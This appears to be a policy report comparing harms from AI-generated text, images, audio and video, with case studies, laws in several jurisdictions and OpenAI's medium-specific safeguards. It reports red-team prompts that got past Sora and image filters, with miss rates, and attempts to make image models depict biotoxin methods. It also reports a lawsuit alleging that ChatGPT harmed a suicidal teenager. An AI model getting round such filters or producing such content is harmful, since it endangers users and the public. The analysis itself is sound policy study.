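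The law on such cases was still unsettled in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who are learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December 2026, including one from a Lebanese father whose son was 15. In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the judge rejected the argument that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers chatbot output. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed, but did not rule on whether they were true.

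The content in this case was plain text from ChatGPT, which is openly an AI product, so every message was in effect labeled as AI-generated. The alleged harm did not depend on imitating a real person or on anyone mistaking something fake for a real recording. If the parents are right, one of the most severe harms in any of these cases came from the least realistic medium.

A voice might have made the harm worse by making the chatbot feel more like a friend. The trial by Fang and colleagues did not find that voice increased loneliness or dependence, but it was too small to detect anything as rare as a suicide. The allegations are about how long the conversations went on and what the company did when it saw signs of danger, which would matter just as much if the chatbot spoke.

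A harm threshold for single requests also works poorly in this case. A sympathetic reply to a sad teenager may be harmless or even helpful by itself, but dangerous as the hundredth in a conversation that has replaced his other conversations. A developer has to assess the whole conversation to detect that danger.

### Synthetic crowds after the capture of Maduro

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within days, AI-made videos of Venezuelans weeping with joy and thanking Donald Trump had drawn millions of views on X.

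The harm is much harder to identify than in the other cases, because these videos didn't humiliate a particular person or take anyone's money. At worst, they gave people abroad false evidence about how Venezuelans felt while governments and voters were deciding what to think of the operation. View counts don't show that anyone believed the clips. Even if people did, the clips might not have changed many minds, since video added little to persuasion in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

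The clips worked as evidence only if people believed they were real footage. People would have taken a cartoon of a cheering crowd as an opinion about the operation, and they would have taken the clips much the same way if the clips had been clearly labeled as AI-generated. The claim that Venezuelans were celebrating would have been less persuasive in a text post.

Venezuelans abroad did celebrate, and anyone could have reposted footage of them with a caption placing it in Caracas. Because that footage was a good substitute for the fake crowds, refusing to generate them would have prevented less harm than refusing to clone an executive's face. The fake crowds also exaggerated something partly true, so it is difficult to say how wrong a viewer who believed them would have been.

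### What case reports leave out

These cases do not show how often such harm happens. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9* of October 2025, a separate answer about fraud in general, quotes police data that recorded 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of that year, up 4.3 per cent from a year earlier. That implies about 19,900 in the first half of 2024, when the police knew of two deepfake frauds in the first five months. But Chen and Hu also cite Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, as reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong in early 2024. The two sets of figures are so far apart that Sumsub and the police are probably counting different things, and neither set can be used to estimate the chance that a particular request leads to fraud.

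Thirty-three lawsuits also can't show whether chatbots raise, lower or have no effect on the number of users who die by suicide. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would die by suicide in any year even if chatbots had no effect. The lawsuits do show that the question is serious enough to study with better data.

Famous cases are also a bad guide to typical severity. The Arup loss was 50 times that of the next largest deepfake fraud on the Hong Kong police's list and 1,000 times that of the smallest. The three losses average about HK$68 million, which is not close to any of them. Arup is well known because the sum was so large, and a developer who treated it as the normal loss from a fake video call would greatly overestimate the expected harm.

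Other harms stay hidden, more often in some media than in others. The Times could count Grok's images because Grok posted them publicly, but nobody outside the company can count what people made in the app. Some women will never learn that such an image of them exists. A company that loses money to a cloned voice may prefer to keep quiet, and a voter who stayed home because of a fake call from the president may still believe it was real. The public record therefore probably overrepresents public images and very large frauds, and underrepresents phone calls and private conversations.

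The table gives a judgement for each case.

| Case | Medium | Did the harm need realism? | Did it need an identifiable person? | Route to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's sexualised pictures | image | probably not, though realism may have made it worse and drawn in more users | yes | injury to the person shown |
| New Hampshire robocall | audio | yes, enough to pass on the telephone | yes, for its authority | false evidence |
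| Arup fraud | video | yes | yes | false evidence, as an identity check |
| Raine lawsuit | text | no | no | effect on the user, as alleged |
| Crowds in Venezuela | video | yes, to count as footage | no | false evidence |

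## How laws treat text, drawings and realistic recordings

Lawmakers and judges have already decided which of these harms justify a rule, and in which media. Statutes and rulings record the reasons people gave when fines and prison sentences depended on the answer. Lawmakers and judges may not have drawn the lines in the right places, though, and in the United States the constitution stops legislators from banning some things they consider harmful.

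### Labels in the EU and China

The EU's main rules on disclosing AI-made content are in Article 50 of the AI Act and have applied since 2 August 2026. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page sets different duties for the companies that provide AI systems and for those who use them.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

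The medium matters much more for "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally. A deployer who makes a deepfake image, audio clip or video must disclose that AI made or altered it. For text, the duty applies only to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even that material is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it.

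There is no such exemption for deepfakes. If an editor has checked both an AI-written article about a politician's bribe and an AI-made photorealistic picture of it, the newspaper has to label only the picture. This difference makes sense if the label is meant to protect the value of recordings as evidence. An editor can check whether an article is true and vouch for it, but checking a synthetic picture can't make it a photograph of a real event.

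The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the exemption for text fairly hard to get. The reviewer has to know the subject and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. An AI-written storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile needs a label unless somebody has reviewed it. Fantasy novels and news summaries that a chatbot gives to a single user don't need one.

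Under the guidelines, photorealism makes an image or video more likely to count as a deepfake but "alone is not determinative", because the content must also be capable of misleading somebody in its likely audience. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake, however realistic it looks, and neither is a cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event. Audio alone can be a deepfake, such as a podcast in the cloned voices of its regular presenters. The likely audience can include children or elderly people who are easier to mislead, and content can be a deepfake even if the deployer didn't intend to mislead anyone.

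The Act's definition refers to "existing" people, objects, places, entities and events, but the Commission also counts anything that could plausibly exist. On that reading, the weeping crowds in the Venezuelan videos would qualify, even though they showed no particular person. An AI-made "phone photo" of a false official notice probably would too, since a sheet of paper is an object. If a company posted the same notice as text on a public web page, the narrower duty for text would apply. If it emailed the notice to one person, neither duty would apply.

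Deployers must still disclose a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. An altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly mocking one of his policies qualifies, but an image of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical or fictional purpose, does not. A work that both informs and entertains needs the ordinary label.

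These rules least affect the people most likely to deceive others. Somebody who makes a bribe video as a hobby isn't a deployer, because the term excludes personal, non-professional activity, and a fraudster won't label a fake video call. According to the guidelines, another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap. It lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video, whatever tool was used to make them, among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

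China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, treat text much like other media. Providers must add visible or audible labels to AI-made text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and record the origin in the file's metadata. Text carries a written notice, and audio carries a spoken notice or a recognisable pattern of sounds. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. Platforms check the metadata and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-made.

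Under the Chinese approach, the paragraph and the cartoon about the bribe would carry labels, as would the video. This rule is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether an output is realistic or whether its subject is of public interest. However, if a birthday poem and a forged notice both carry the label, it does little to help readers tell which is meant to deceive them. Text also loses its label most easily, because anyone can copy a paragraph without it.

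### Meta's rule about AI video

The Oversight Board's February 2024 decision on a looped clip of Biden is a good test of a rule that covers one medium and one technology, although the rule is a social media company's and not a law. In the original footage, from October 2022, Biden had just voted with his adult granddaughter. He put an "I Voted" sticker on her upper chest, where she showed him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. A user looped the moment when his hand touched her and posted the result with a caption calling him a paedophile.

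Meta's rule on manipulated media didn't cover the clip, but the Board saw no good reason to limit the rule to AI or to words that people hadn't said. It noted that people often alter media without AI and that the results can be just as misleading. It also thought that fake audio could mislead people at least as much as fake video, because it contains fewer signs that it is fake. The experiments by Groh and colleagues support this, since people judged political speeches less accurately from audio alone than from video with sound.

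Meta announced its changes that April. In May it began labelling a wider range of AI-made video, audio and images, and in July it stopped removing posts solely for breaking its old rule on manipulated video. The policy now covered more content but treated it less severely, as the Board had recommended. A company can label many more posts than it would remove, because a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken removal.

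Mistaken labels still annoy people. Photographers complained when Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched, and in July 2024 the company changed the label to "AI info".

### Election deepfakes in court

Several American states have passed laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates. Most of these laws cover images, audio and video but not text, so judges have had to consider whether false video deserves less protection than false text.

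In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement labelled as parody, in which Kamala Harris's cloned voice described her as a "diversity hire". California then passed a law, AB 2839, against knowingly or recklessly distributing certain deceptive audio or visual media about elections, and Kohls sued. The law covered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record and that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

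In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law. He accepted that deepfakes pose serious risks, but he compared online videos to the newspaper advertisements and political cartoons of earlier times and held that the constitution protects criticism of politicians in any new medium. He also thought the state had less restrictive options, because people can answer false speech with true speech and can already sue for defamation. He struck the law down in August 2025.

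His 2024 ruling did distinguish between media, but because of the burden that labels put on the speaker. The law allowed satire if it carried a disclosure, and in a video the disclosure had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Kohls said this would have filled his whole screen. For audio, the law required a spoken notice, and the judge let that part stand for now because it wasn't unduly burdensome. So lawmakers who want courts to uphold a labeling requirement may need different rules for different media, even if the harm is the same in each.

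Minnesota's law defines a deepfake partly by whether a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls challenged that law too, but in January 2025 another federal judge found that he had no standing to sue over his labelled parodies. She reasoned that the law didn't apply to them because no reasonable person would believe them. A realism test like this can protect satire without a separate exemption. The judge turned down a second plaintiff for waiting too long, so she didn't decide whether the law was constitutional.

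Minnesota also limits its definition of a deepfake to fakes that depend substantially on technical means rather than on human impersonation. A skilled mimic could therefore record the New Hampshire robocall without making a deepfake under this law, even if voters couldn't tell the difference. The objection to Meta's old rule applies here too.

The defamation law that Judge Mendez preferred has also distinguished between media. English law traditionally treats libel, which is in a lasting form such as print, more strictly than slander, which is usually spoken. The distinction depends on how long a statement lasts, not on whether it looks like a recording. Somebody suing for slander generally has to prove a financial loss, which isn't required for libel. Libel doesn't have to be in words. In 1894 the Court of Appeal accepted that Madame Tussauds could libel a man by displaying a waxwork of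 him near its Chamber of Horrors after his murder trial had ended without a conviction.

### Intimate images of adults

Laws on intimate images have a different purpose. They protect the person shown, and labels do little for that person.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added a ban on "nudification" to the AI Act that applies from 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Lawmakers agreed on it after the outrage over Grok's images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

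A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Merely building a model with the technical ability is still legal. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine for failing to mark AI output is less than half as much.

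The ban covers only realistic depictions, meaning those that show the person's face, voice or body in a credible, real-life manner. The setting can be absurd, and the body doesn't have to match the person's real one, but cartoonish and physically impossible bodies are outside the ban. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks the picture is genuine, so clearly labeling an intimate deepfake as fake wouldn't make it acceptable.

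The regulation's preamble describes the material as sexual violence that injures people's dignity, autonomy and private life and can cause lasting psychological harm. These reasons don't fully explain why the ban is limited to realistic depictions, since a recognisable nude cartoon could do some of the same harm. The European Union refers to realism when it explains why the ban is a justified interference with freedom of expression, partly because it is "closely tailored" to realistic depictions of identifiable people. Lawmakers therefore seem to have included the limit mainly to leave room for art, and it is weak evidence that they thought drawings harmless.

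The ban also leaves out partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures that provoked it. Those pictures may break other laws, but the ban is unlikely to prevent a repeat of that episode.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, give another reason to doubt that the ban will be enough. They searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material, and report that about one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time, or about 3 per cent of the women in the Parliament. Another 22 members appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. The researchers argue that most of the harm is on small, often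 foreign sites, where EU law is hard to enforce.

American federal law regulates publication rather than the AI system. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm and the image isn't a matter of public concern. The Act has separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an image made with AI or other technology that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell from an authentic one.

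This test is narrower than the European one. Suppose somebody publishes a flawless intimate deepfake with the word "FAKE" across it in large letters. On a literal reading, it might not be a forgery, because a reasonable person who views the whole image can tell it from an authentic one. A court might decide that the label isn't part of the depiction, but the wording doesn't settle the question. Exempting labelled deepfakes would fit poorly with the survey by Kugler and Pace, in which labels hardly made pornographic deepfakes seem less wrong. Visible flaws could also put a clumsy deepfake outside the test, even though it may still humiliate its subject.

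Congress punishes a forgery that passes the test almost as severely as an authentic image. Publishing either kind carries up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a minor. The maximum sentences differ only for threats. Threatening to publish an authentic image of an adult carries up to two years, compared with 18 months for a forgery. The offences cover only visual depictions, so they exclude fake sex recordings that are audio only, though a system that makes one could break the EU ban.

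Platforms have a broader duty. Since May 2026, they have had to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty refers to intimate visual depictions in general and doesn't repeat the test for forgeries. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique, likewise describes the removal system as potentially covering more content than the crimes do. A recognisable explicit drawing might therefore be subject to removal even though nobody could go to prison for posting it. Platforms also have little reason to contest a request, since the Act protects them when they remove an apparently unlawful image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

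Shultz and colleagues report that the UK now also requires removal within 48 hours, while EU law has no fixed deadline. Americans have been able to sue under federal law over real intimate images since 2022, but according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, it is unsettled whether that law covers forgeries. Courts could infer from the separate offences in the new Act that Congress meant the older law to cover only real images.

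### Sexual images of children

The law on child sexual abuse material distinguishes most sharply between recordings, drawings and words, and American courts have explained why in some detail.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of real children even when the images aren't obscene, mainly because making them involves abuse. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that a wholly computer-generated image records no crime and that making one victimizes nobody. It also noted that the law's wording would cover a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene and films in which adult actors play teenagers.

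The government had argued that realistic fakes would make it harder to convict people who had real images, because defendants could claim that theirs were computer-generated, a form of the liar's dividend. The majority replied that the state can't ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but gave the government's argument more weight. He noted that the government hadn't shown that any defendant had succeeded with such a claim, but he left open a different answer if technology made these claims succeed. With today's image generators, that condition is much closer to being met than it was in 2002.

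Congress tried again in 2003, banning computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. The law expressly excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings from this definition. Whether the ban is constitutional for images that involve no real child is still debatable, since the reasoning in *Ashcroft* didn't depend on the images being unrealistic. The ban on altered pictures of an identifiable child is more secure constitutionally. The Court left that ban in place in 2002, noting that such pictures affect the interests of real children, and federal appeals courts have since upheld convictions for them.

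A different section of the 2003 law covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, even if the child depicted doesn't exist. However, in most cases prosecutors have to prove that the image is obscene. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), that means the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

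In *Kaplan v. California*, decided on the same day as *Miller*, the Court held that words alone can be obscene. The owner of an adult bookshop had sold an undercover police officer a sexually explicit book with no pictures. The Court accepted that people respond differently to printed words and to explicit pictures, and that books have "a different and preferred place in our hierarchy of values". But it thought this preference had limits, and applied the same test to text and pictures.

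In the terms of the bribe example, *Kaplan* sets one threshold for every medium, but the strictness will probably differ in practice, with pictures failing the obscenity test more often than prose. *Ferber* removes that test altogether for recordings of real abuse. The rule is based on the abuse that took place in front of the camera, so it doesn't extend to a synthetic recording merely because it looks the same.

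In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeals court upheld a man's convictions for receiving obscene cartoons of children and for sending and receiving obscene text-only emails. It was no defense that the cartoons showed no real child or that the emails had no pictures.

American law protects people who keep obscene material at home, but this protection doesn't cover images of real child abuse. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on it to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of producing and distributing them continue. The government appealed against the dismissal.

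The law in England and Wales draws many of the same distinctions without a constitutional test of this kind. It has three categories of image: photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. A photograph is a recording, and a pseudo-photograph is any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Parliament added pseudo-photographs in 1994 with the same penalties as photographs, up to ten years in prison for making or distributing them. In 2009 it added prohibited images, which include drawings, cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs. A prohibited image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or obscene, and must have certain sexual content. Possessing one carries up to three years in prison.

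| Sexual material about children | US federal law | England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a real child | illegal without proof of obscenity | illegal if indecent |
| Synthetic image that looks like a photograph | banned by statute, but open to constitutional challenge if no real child is involved | same offences and penalties as a photograph |
| Drawing or cartoon | generally illegal only if obscene | illegal to possess if it meets the stricter test for prohibited images |
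| Written story | illegal to distribute if obscene | illegal to publish if obscene |

The British categories depend mostly on an image's appearance, but also on its origin. A tracing of an indecent photograph counts as a photograph even if it looks like a drawing. That makes sense if the concern is the child in the original picture, and it stops people from escaping the stricter law by using a filter to turn photographs into sketches.

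British law is no more lenient towards text than towards audio or video when the material gives advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess such material in any of these forms, with up to three years in prison. The material does harm by giving people usable information, so its realism is irrelevant. By contrast, a person can legally own some written fiction that would be illegal to publish.

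### What brings an output under each rule

The table sorts the main rules by the four properties that most often bring an output within them.

| Rule | Medium | Realism needed? | Identifiable person needed? | Topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU deepfake label | image, audio, video | yes, enough to mislead | no | any |
| EU text label | text | no | no | matters of public interest |
| EU nudification ban | image, audio, video | yes, but nobody has to be deceived | yes | sexual |
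| US crime of publishing an intimate forgery | image, video | yes, indistinguishable from authentic | yes | sexual |
| US removal duty | image, video | apparently not | yes | sexual |
| US obscenity law | any | no | no | sexual |
| UK pseudo-photographs | image, video | yes | no | sexual images of children |
| UK prohibited images | image, video | no | no | sexual images of children |
| UK ban on abuse manuals | any | no | no | guidance on abusing children |
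| China's labels | any | no | no | any |
| California's election law, struck down | image, audio, video | yes | usually | elections |

No rule in the table restricts an output just because it is a video. The rules that leave out text apply only to outputs that are realistic, sexual or both. When lawmakers restrict text, they choose a narrow topic. Only China's labeling rules cover every medium and topic, and they are among the mildest measures because they don't stop anyone from making or publishing anything. Most rules with severe penalties apply only under several conditions. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, since people can be imprisoned even for drawings of children who don't exist.

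The reasons for using realism as a test vary more than the tests themselves. The EU's deepfake labelling rule uses it because fakes mislead people, the nudification ban because lawmakers wanted to spare art, and the 2003 US law because a court had rejected a broader rule. A developer who copies one of these tests should therefore check that the reason applies. The US test for intimate forgeries, for example, would be a bad model for a company's own rule, because a company doesn't have to satisfy the First Amendment to refuse a request for a nude watercolour of a real person.

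## How AI developers set limits for each medium

An AI company can refuse lawful requests, so it has more freedom than a legislature to treat media differently. OpenAI, which has made products in all four media, has varied its limits by medium for some kinds of content but not others. It planned to allow erotic text but not erotic pictures, and it blocked its video app from depicting most real people, but its limits on dangerous biological information are much the same for text and images.

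### Erotic text without erotic pictures

In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content in its Model Spec, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism". Fortune (2025) reported that the new version permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts. That October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed letting verified adults use ChatGPT for erotica, saying the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

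OpenAI's plan, which became known as adult mode, would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations but not make explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, a description that doesn't explain the distinction.

There are plausible reasons to allow sexual content only in text. An erotic story about an invented couple mostly affects whoever reads it. A system that makes explicit pictures also has to avoid depicting real people and children, and one mistake can harm somebody who has never used the product or produce an illegal image. But a text-only rule also excludes a watercolour nude of an invented adult and the same erotic story read aloud in a stock voice, neither of which harms a real person.

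OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, unanimously objected to the AI-written erotica that this rule still allowed, warning that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Refusing to generate pictures doesn't reduce that risk. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues didn't test erotica, but it found that heavier users had worse outcomes whether their chatbot used voice or text.

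The council also expected minors to gain access to adult mode. At one point OpenAI's age check classified about 12 per cent of underage users as adults. Around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

This error is a reason to be cautious about adult mode as a whole, because a teenager who passes the check for text would also pass it for images. It supports setting different limits for different media only if explicit images harm teenagers more than explicit conversations do.

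In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved adult mode, which would have let ChatGPT write erotica. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes pushback from all three groups. According to Axios, investors became alarmed after users got Grok to make illegal sexual images of children. Alarm over images therefore helped to end a plan for text.

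OpenAI cited a lack of evidence when it dropped its plan to release an erotic chatbot. It wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect users and society, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). This reasoning supports a stricter limit on a use whose effects nobody has measured well, even when that use is text.

*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the project still had no launch date in September 2026 and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. OpenAI therefore had not learned whether its line between smut and pornography would work in practice.

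### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, none of which refers to a medium. One is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Even without a rule about video, a model that follows this could draw the bribe scene as a cartoon but refuse to make a video of it, because the foreseeable consequences differ.

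Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. But he noticed that the highest-level rules in the new text put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information or breaking the law.

The emphasis on law could reintroduce distinctions between media. The EU's ban on nudification covers images, video and audio but not text, and the American crime of publishing an intimate forgery covers only visual depictions. A model that avoids breaking those laws will be stricter about a fake nude than about a written sexual account of the same person, even though neither is mentioned in its own guidance.

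Mowshowitz also points out a new instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. It may be meant mainly for AI agents that delegate to other agents, but taken literally, it would also stop a chatbot from passing an image tool something the chatbot isn't allowed to write.

### Real people in Sora videos

OpenAI said its policies were tighter for Sora than for its image generator because of greater realism, motion and audio. But the detailed rules depended heavily on whether a video showed a real person.

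When OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025, it restricted uploads of images that featured a photorealistic person and didn't accept video uploads. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app also refused to make videos of public figures from written prompts. It blocked videos of other real people unless they had given consent through a feature that let users control their own likeness.

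These rules prohibited fake videos of a politician, whether they showed the politician taking a bribe or eating a sandwich. This severely restricted satire, but it meant that nobody had to judge whether a particular scene was damaging, and users couldn't get a harmless clip of a politician and then add a false caption.

OpenAI soon loosened part of this. By March 2026, users could upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos after attesting that everyone shown had consented. An attestation is weak protection against someone who wants to humiliate an ex-partner, since that person will lie. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it filtered these videos more strictly than those of people who had registered their own likeness. It also watermarked these videos whenever users shared them.

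The filters checked video frames, descriptions of the scene and transcripts of the sound. A transcript lets a developer apply its text rules to speech, which works for threats or instructions, but it can't show whose voice is used. The New Hampshire robocall would have looked fairly innocent as a transcript, because most of its force came from sounding like Joe Biden. Sora relied on the same consent feature for voices as for faces.

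OpenAI tested the filters with thousands of prompts designed to get round them. The table converts its results into the two kinds of error.

| Content | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity or sex, without a person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Nudity or sex, with a person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
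| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

Strictness varied by topic within one medium. For self-harm, the filter missed about one unsafe video in 330 and blocked about one harmless video in 19. For political persuasion, it missed one unsafe video in 22 and blocked one harmless video in 75. OpenAI may have set a lower blocking threshold for self-harm, which would produce fewer misses and more false alarms, although some topics may also be easier to classify.

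In the two rows on sexual content, the filter also made fewer errors of both kinds when a video used somebody's likeness. A lower threshold alone would have reduced misses but increased false alarms, so either the filter was better at classifying these videos or the test videos were easier.

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, so it is no longer a current example, but the closure doesn't show that Sora's limits had failed. The Next Web counts the decision to close it among three product reversals in one week, along with adult mode and the collapse of a planned $1 billion investment from Disney.

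### Realism in the rules for ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) warn, in almost the same words, of a new danger from greater realism, which could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events, including political and sexual ones.

Neither card reports a test of how often people mistake the pictures for photographs. The tests use prompts designed to produce forbidden images and sort the results by topic. For Images 2.5, a category called "other" includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, religious satire, and attempts to trick the model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the more realistic model is better or worse at refusing to make deepfakes.

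The tests measure how often forbidden content reaches the user. Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. Across all topics, the rate was 1.09 per cent for Sunburst and 1.41 per cent for Flare, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the filters did not become noticeably less effective as the images became more realistic.

When testers asked Sunburst for forbidden sexual images, the system blocked 89.1 per cent of the attempts. For forbidden political images, it blocked only 9.2 per cent, and in 90.4 per cent of cases the model produced something safe instead. The difference probably reflects the nature of the requests as much as OpenAI's tolerance. A model can respond to a request for a deceptive campaign picture with an ordinary campaign picture, but it is harder to make a safe version of a sexually explicit request.

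The earlier card also shows why a developer needs different tools for images even if it wants the same limits as for text. In the standard mode of Images 2.0, 685 of 3,112 test images broke the rules. A check on the prompt would have caught 529 of them, and a check on the finished image would have caught 598. Together, the two checks would have caught 658 and missed 27.

A short prompt can produce a picture full of details that the user never typed, so checking only the prompt would have missed 156 forbidden pictures, nearly a quarter of them. In the model's "thinking" mode, which lets it reason and search the web before it draws, the prompt check missed more than half.

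OpenAI reports another change in how it evaluates images. It used to match them against a list of forbidden types, and now it judges the risk of real harm from the output. In principle, this is close to judging by the route to harm. OpenAI still sorts its published results by topic, so outsiders can't see how it judges a photorealistic picture compared with a drawing of the same thing.

### Dangerous information inside a picture

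Image generators can now produce dense, legible text, so an image can contain a page of instructions. A developer that refused to write a recipe for a toxin but allowed the same recipe as a poster would do little to keep users from getting it.

Before OpenAI released Images 2.0, its testers tried to get the model to produce images, such as infographics, that would help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found that a few were accurate enough to potentially help. In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model rated High for biological risk, the level at which its Preparedness Framework calls for stronger protection.

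For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted the tests it uses for language models. It gave the image models the same questions about biology and hacking and told them to generate a picture showing their working and a final answer. It graded only the final answer, using the existing criteria. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in either field.

OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A monitoring model checks every image going in or out against a version of the biological safety policy written for images. OpenAI found that this monitor and its equivalent for text had comparable recall (the share of forbidden items caught) and precision (the share of flagged items that are forbidden).

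For harmful instructions, OpenAI used the same questions and the same threshold across media, and it checked that enforcement worked about as well in each. This is because instructions that work are as dangerous in a picture as in text. OpenAI's other rules are only similar across media.

OpenAI may even be slightly stricter with images than with text, if it would release a text model with the same scores but without High-level safeguards. The expert's findings are a fair reason for this, because the later test could underestimate what pictures add. That test was a question-and-answer test adapted from text, so it doesn't measure whether a diagram of an apparatus teaches a novice something that a paragraph can't.

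OpenAI also changed how it assesses the risk of hacking. The card for Images 2.0 dismissed the risk on the grounds that an image model can't create and run code in a way that would scale up attacks. The card for Images 2.5 reports a test. Testing seems better, since a person can retype code from a picture or have another program read it.

OpenAI adds the monitor's findings to the signals it uses to detect continuing biological misuse, and it may suspend an account that shows a pattern of such misuse. This helps against someone who asks for half of a procedure in text and the other half as a chart.

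### When a picture starts to move

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced on 4 November that the image tool could make GIFs, which are short, silent animations. OpenAI suggests using them to animate mascots and product shots. It has published a system card for this version too, covering capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and provenance.

GIFs create a problem for any rule that separates images from video. Of the three reasons for Sora's tighter policies, realism and motion can apply to a photorealistic GIF, and only sound does not. A silent fake can still deceive people. In the political speech experiments by Groh and colleagues, people told real from fake much less accurately in silent video than in video with sound. The clip that led the Oversight Board to criticise Meta's policy was also a loop of a few seconds.

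When deciding how to limit animations, a developer would do better to ask whether the result could pass for footage of a real person or event than to apply its video rules to anything that moves. A dancing cartoon mascot needs fewer checks than a realistic still image of a politician taking a bribe.

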